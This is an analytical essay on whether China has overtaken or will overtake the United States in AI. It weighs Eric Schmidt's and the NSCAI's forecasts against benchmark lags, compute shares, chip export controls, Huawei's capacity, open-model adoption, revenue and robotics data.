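By late 2024 Schmidt had changed his mind, telling Bloomberg that he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind. He said that new Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen, rivalled the best American ones and that "it looks like they've caught up or they're very close behind", according to CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition*. He also spoke at Harvard at about the same time. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development*, by the student reporters Mao and Patel, describes China's "newfound lead", but none of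 the remarks it quotes directly goes that far. A year later, again at Harvard, he warned that a shortage of capital could make China fall behind, according to Chang's *Schmidt says China’s AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*.

In May 2026 Schmidt spoke in Washington at an exhibition run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank he founded. IT之家's *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026), a Chinese news report, confirms the occasion. According to a machine-made transcript, Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, he recalled that a year earlier he had thought China was "1 to 2 years behind". He said the latest analysis put it "within 6 months", which he called "a nanosecond" in his world, but he didn't say whose analysis it was. On 22 October he told a business conference in San Francisco that the gap was about six months, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), a short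 item in Chinese.

| Date | Schmidt's estimate of China's lag | Measurements from about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Before late 2024 | 2 to 2.5 years | Never more than 14 months on the ECI since 2023 |
| Late 2024 | None, or very little | DeepSeek-R1 five Arena points behind in February 2025 |
| Spring 2025, as recalled in 2026 | 1 to 2 years | China needed about 7.5 months to match o3, released in April 2025 |
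| May 2026 | Under 6 months | About 5 months on the ECI, about 8 according to CAISI |
| October 2026 | About 6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI for Kimi K3 in July |

Schmidt's early estimate of China's lag was too long. His late 2024 estimate fits the Arena votes well but not the ECI, on which the lag never fell below four months. His estimate for spring 2025 is odd, because it implies that China fell back by a year or more within months of having "caught up". He may have misremembered it. His two 2026 figures are close to what others measured.

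### The verdict for 2025

China was not better than the United States at AI by 2025, judged by each country's best general-purpose models. This conclusion changes little with the month chosen. DeepSeek-R1 was roughly level with the best American model in user voting at the start of the year, and Chinese models were well behind on harder tests by the end. Schmidt's own later estimates don't support the claim that China was ahead either, except for those he made during a few weeks of alarm in late 2024.

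China did lead in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, released in July 2025, scored 145.3 on the ECI, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released the following month, scored 139.6. That lead would count towards the State Council's narrower goal for 2025, but it falls well short of Schmidt's "better than us".

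## The 2021 commission's warning and the 2030 date

The deadlines for two of the predictions have not yet passed. Schmidt's latest date was 2030, and the decade covered by the March 2021 warning from NSCAI, the commission he chaired, ends in March 2031. As of late 2026, China is far behind the United States in computing power, private investment and AI revenue. It is ahead in industrial robots and patents, and its free models are spreading quickly. The commission's warning is hard to judge because it applied only if the United States stayed on its 2021 course, and the country has since changed course in several respects.

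### Three versions of one warning

The commissioners worded the warning in three ways. The mildest is in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, where Schmidt and Work wrote that they "take seriously China's ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade. That isn't a prediction, since someone can take an ambition seriously and still expect it to fail. In the executive summary, NSCAI wrote that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to surpass the United States in the next decade "if current trends do not change". In the introduction, the commissioners wrote that the United States would likely lose its lead if it did not act. Only this last version indicates how probable the outcome was, and "likely" is vague.

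Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) repeated the executive summary's sentence in *Joint Written Testimony* to two House subcommittees on 12 March 2021. The sentence expressed the commission's own judgement, unlike the three dates of 2017.

A forecast of the form "if A, then B" fails only when A happens and B does not:

| | China leads by March 2031 | China does not lead by March 2031 |
|---|---|---|
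| American trends stay as they were in 2021 | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
| American trends change | Not tested | Not tested |

Forecasting competitions usually cancel a conditional question when its condition isn't met, but the public rarely sets aside a conditional prediction for that reason. Suppose the commissioners put the chance of a Chinese lead at 70% if the United States didn't act and 20% if it did. If the United States then acted and stayed ahead, that was the result they expected, but anyone who remembered only the headline would call the warning a false alarm. Still, a continued American lead can't by itself show that the commission was right, because a baseless warning would be followed by the same outcome.

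The executive summary's wording is also harder to prove wrong than the introduction's. If nothing had changed and China had still failed to overtake the United States, the commissioners could have replied that the summary described what China was able to do.

### What changed after March 2021

The commission published dozens of recommendations. Four of them bear most directly on the race with China:

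| Advice | What followed |
|---|---|
| Double non-defence federal spending on AI research every year, to reach $32 billion a year by 2026 | Spending stayed in the low single-digit billions through at least 2024 |
| Spend perhaps $35 billion on reviving American chip manufacturing | The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies |
| Limit sales of advanced chipmaking tools to China, together with allies | The United States imposed controls in October 2022; the Netherlands and Japan added their own in 2023 |
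| Attract and keep more foreign experts through visa and green-card reform | Congress passed no broad reform in the years that followed, and in September 2025 the president put a $100,000 fee on many new skilled-worker visas |

The US government followed the commission's advice on hardware but mostly ignored its advice on research funding and talent. The October 2022 export controls went further than the executive summary advised, covering advanced AI chips as well as the tools for making them.

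It's hard to say how much of this the commission caused. Congress had authorised the chip subsidies in a defence law enacted in January 2021, two months before the final report, though it did not fund them until 2022. The commission had been sending Congress recommendations for two years by then, and in their testimony Schmidt and colleagues thanked legislators for adopting several of them in that law. But legislators had other reasons to act, including a chip shortage that Schmidt and Work said had cost one American carmaker an estimated $2.5 billion. The commission probably contributed to both policies, but there is no good evidence that either would have failed without it.

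The biggest change was the growth in private investment, which owed little to the commission. Private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025, against $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. That ratio of 23 to 1 exaggerates the gap, since it leaves out Chinese state funds and what large companies spend from their own profits, but the gap is still enormous. Schmidt and Work had expected the government to pay, and envisioned "hundreds of billions in federal spending". Investors supplied the money instead, most of it after they saw from ChatGPT that people would buy an AI product.

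The condition in the forecast therefore no longer holds, so the forecast is largely void. That doesn't vindicate the commissioners. If the investment boom would have come anyway, America's "current trends" in 2021 were already better than they thought, and their warning did not avert much. The commissioners have a stronger case on chips, where government policy did change China's position.

### Who has the computing power

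Epoch AI has published several estimates of the American and Chinese shares of the world's AI compute. Its estimates of China's share differ by a factor of three.

| What the estimate counts | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Leading AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% |
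| AI chips by final destination, since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |

The first estimate covers clusters (large groups of chips working together) that Epoch AI could identify from public information, so it depends on what companies disclose. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same data, treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

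Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) instead starts from chip sales and assigns the chips to their owners. By that count, all Chinese companies together had less compute than any one of the top American cloud companies, and China's share had been falling. It leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The third estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, relies on customs records and includes chips that China makes itself.

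Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between 5% and 10%. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, the usual unit for comparing AI chips, into China through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about a third of all the compute in China. If the 5% estimate covers only the other two-thirds, the full share is about 8%.

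Rented computing would raise China's share further. Chinese companies will have remote access to the equivalent of about a million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The 2026 figure is roughly half of what Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies was physically in China at the end of 2025. China therefore probably has around a tenth of the world's AI compute on its own soil and can use noticeably more.

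### Huawei's chips and Schmidt's doubts

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has built one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and inferred from that how much power the computers inside could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were there.

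Cottier and Bye estimated that Horinger's three working buildings hold about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Much of the gap comes from the chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about three-quarters of the work of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 each do about two and a half times as much as an H100. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

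The gap extends beyond one data centre to Huawei's total output. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together make a compute gap of about 100 to 1. Even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's own supply, Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

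Schmidt is more pessimistic about the controls. According to IT之家, he said in May 2026 that he and others in government had worked hard to keep AI chips out of China, and that the policy had seemed to work but was beginning to fail. He said this was because Chinese engineers had built top models on weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and used software to get around its limitations. Mirror Weekly's Ukrainian report *«Китай у ШІ відстає від нас лише на пів року»* (2026) also reports him as saying that the export limits had not stopped Beijing. He had already doubted in 2017 that such limits would work.

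Some evidence supports him. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia, at least on paper, as the main source of new AI computing power in China during the year to April 2026. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese-made chips starting to run popular models and, more recently, to train them. The lag between the best American and Chinese models also shortened in early 2026.

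But Schmidt was judging the controls by the quality of China's best models, while Epoch AI measures how many chips China has. The controls can limit China's chip supply without holding back its best models. A laboratory can train one excellent model on a modest share of the world's compute, particularly if it uses methods that others have already worked out. Serving that model to a billion people or running many experiments at once takes far more. For a claim about dominating industries, the number of chips matters at least as much as the quality of the best models.

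The controls are also hard to judge because they have been leaky and unstable. Early in 2026 Washington allowed sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than those it had previously let China buy, although Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports. Janet Egan of CNAS told TIME that limited access to chips had been the main constraint on Chinese AI and that the new rule would significantly boost Chinese AI. In December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) reported in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China anyway, almost nine times the power supply in use for computing at Horinger.

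Washington tightened the rules again in November, when the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to American AI technology (*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, 2026). On 3 December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about diverted chips. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes the government as choosing between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement, and considers something in between most likely. That choice will affect China's position in 2030 more than anything Huawei is expected to do by itself.

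### Who uses Chinese AI, and who earns from it

Schmidt's argument had shifted by 2025. In a New York Times essay that August, *Silicon Valley Is Drifting Out of Touch With the Rest of America*, he and Selina Xu wrote that American companies were fixated on building AI that surpasses humans, while China concentrated on putting existing AI to use. On this view, China could win the economic contest without ever having the best model. In October 2026, according to China Daily, he predicted that most countries would end up using Chinese models because they are cheap and China deploys them quickly. He also said that the competition was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy.

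The early evidence on downloads supports him. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of open-model downloads in the year to August 2025, just ahead of American companies at about 16%. Downloads are a crude measure, since one firm's automated systems can fetch the same model thousands of times. On OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many competing models, Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of usage over the year to November 2025 and came close to 30% in some weeks. That share is probably higher than in the whole market, because OpenRouter's customers compare models more than most people do.

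American companies also use Chinese open-weight models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that start-ups and large firms were adopting them because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and wanted to bar the models from federal contract work. The chairs had an interest in making the problem sound large, but companies like these probably wouldn't build products on models that didn't work.

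Poorer countries have even more reason to choose these models. Eric Olander of the China-Global South Project told CNN that a low-cost model from DeepSeek or Moonshot AI may be more useful to developers there than a somewhat stronger one that requires an expensive subscription and a foreign cloud provider. InternetUA's *ШІ-перегони США та Китаю* (2026), which summarises the CNN report, adds that 29 countries had joined the AI cooperation organisation that Xi Jinping founded in July. The models' appeal depends on their staying freely available, and their developers could decide to restrict them.

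Giving models away is also a poor way to make money. When Cursor's maker builds on a Chinese model, for example, its customers pay an American company. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The comparison leaves out Google and Microsoft, so the full gap between Chinese and American AI revenue is probably wider.

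The Chinese government's own figures are much more favorable. The industry ministry put the core AI industry at over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the 2017 plan's target for that year and already above its target for 2030. But officials decide what counts as "core", and the targets did not include a share of the world market.

China's lead is clearest in factories. The International Federation of Robotics reports that China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than half the world's total, while the United States installed about 34,000. Many of these robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, but they give Chinese companies more places to apply it, which fits Schmidt's 2025 argument.

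Patents and papers are weaker evidence of dominance. Stanford HAI found in its 2025 index that China received about 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2023 and published almost a quarter of AI papers. But American institutions produced 50 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2023, compared with 34 from Chinese institutions.

### Towards the 2030 claim, or away from it

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divided the AI business into eight layers and judged who was ahead in each. They compared China with the "G7+", a group of advanced economies that includes the United States. This is a harder test for China than Schmidt's comparison with the United States alone.

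| Layer | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity infrastructure | G7+ slightly ahead |
| Connected devices | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7+ dominant |

"Parity" in models overstates China's position, given a lag of several months, but the rest of the table agrees well with the other evidence. Raw materials, electricity, devices, robots and the spread of open-weight models support the 2030 claim. Chips, cloud computing, private investment and revenue count against it, and these measures have the widest gaps and are slow to change. A country can switch to a cheap Chinese model in months, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will be even further behind Nvidia in 2028 than it is now.

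On present evidence, China is unlikely to "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030 if that means earning most of the money or running most of the computing. It could plausibly dominate AI in manufactured goods by then and supply the free models that much of the world uses.
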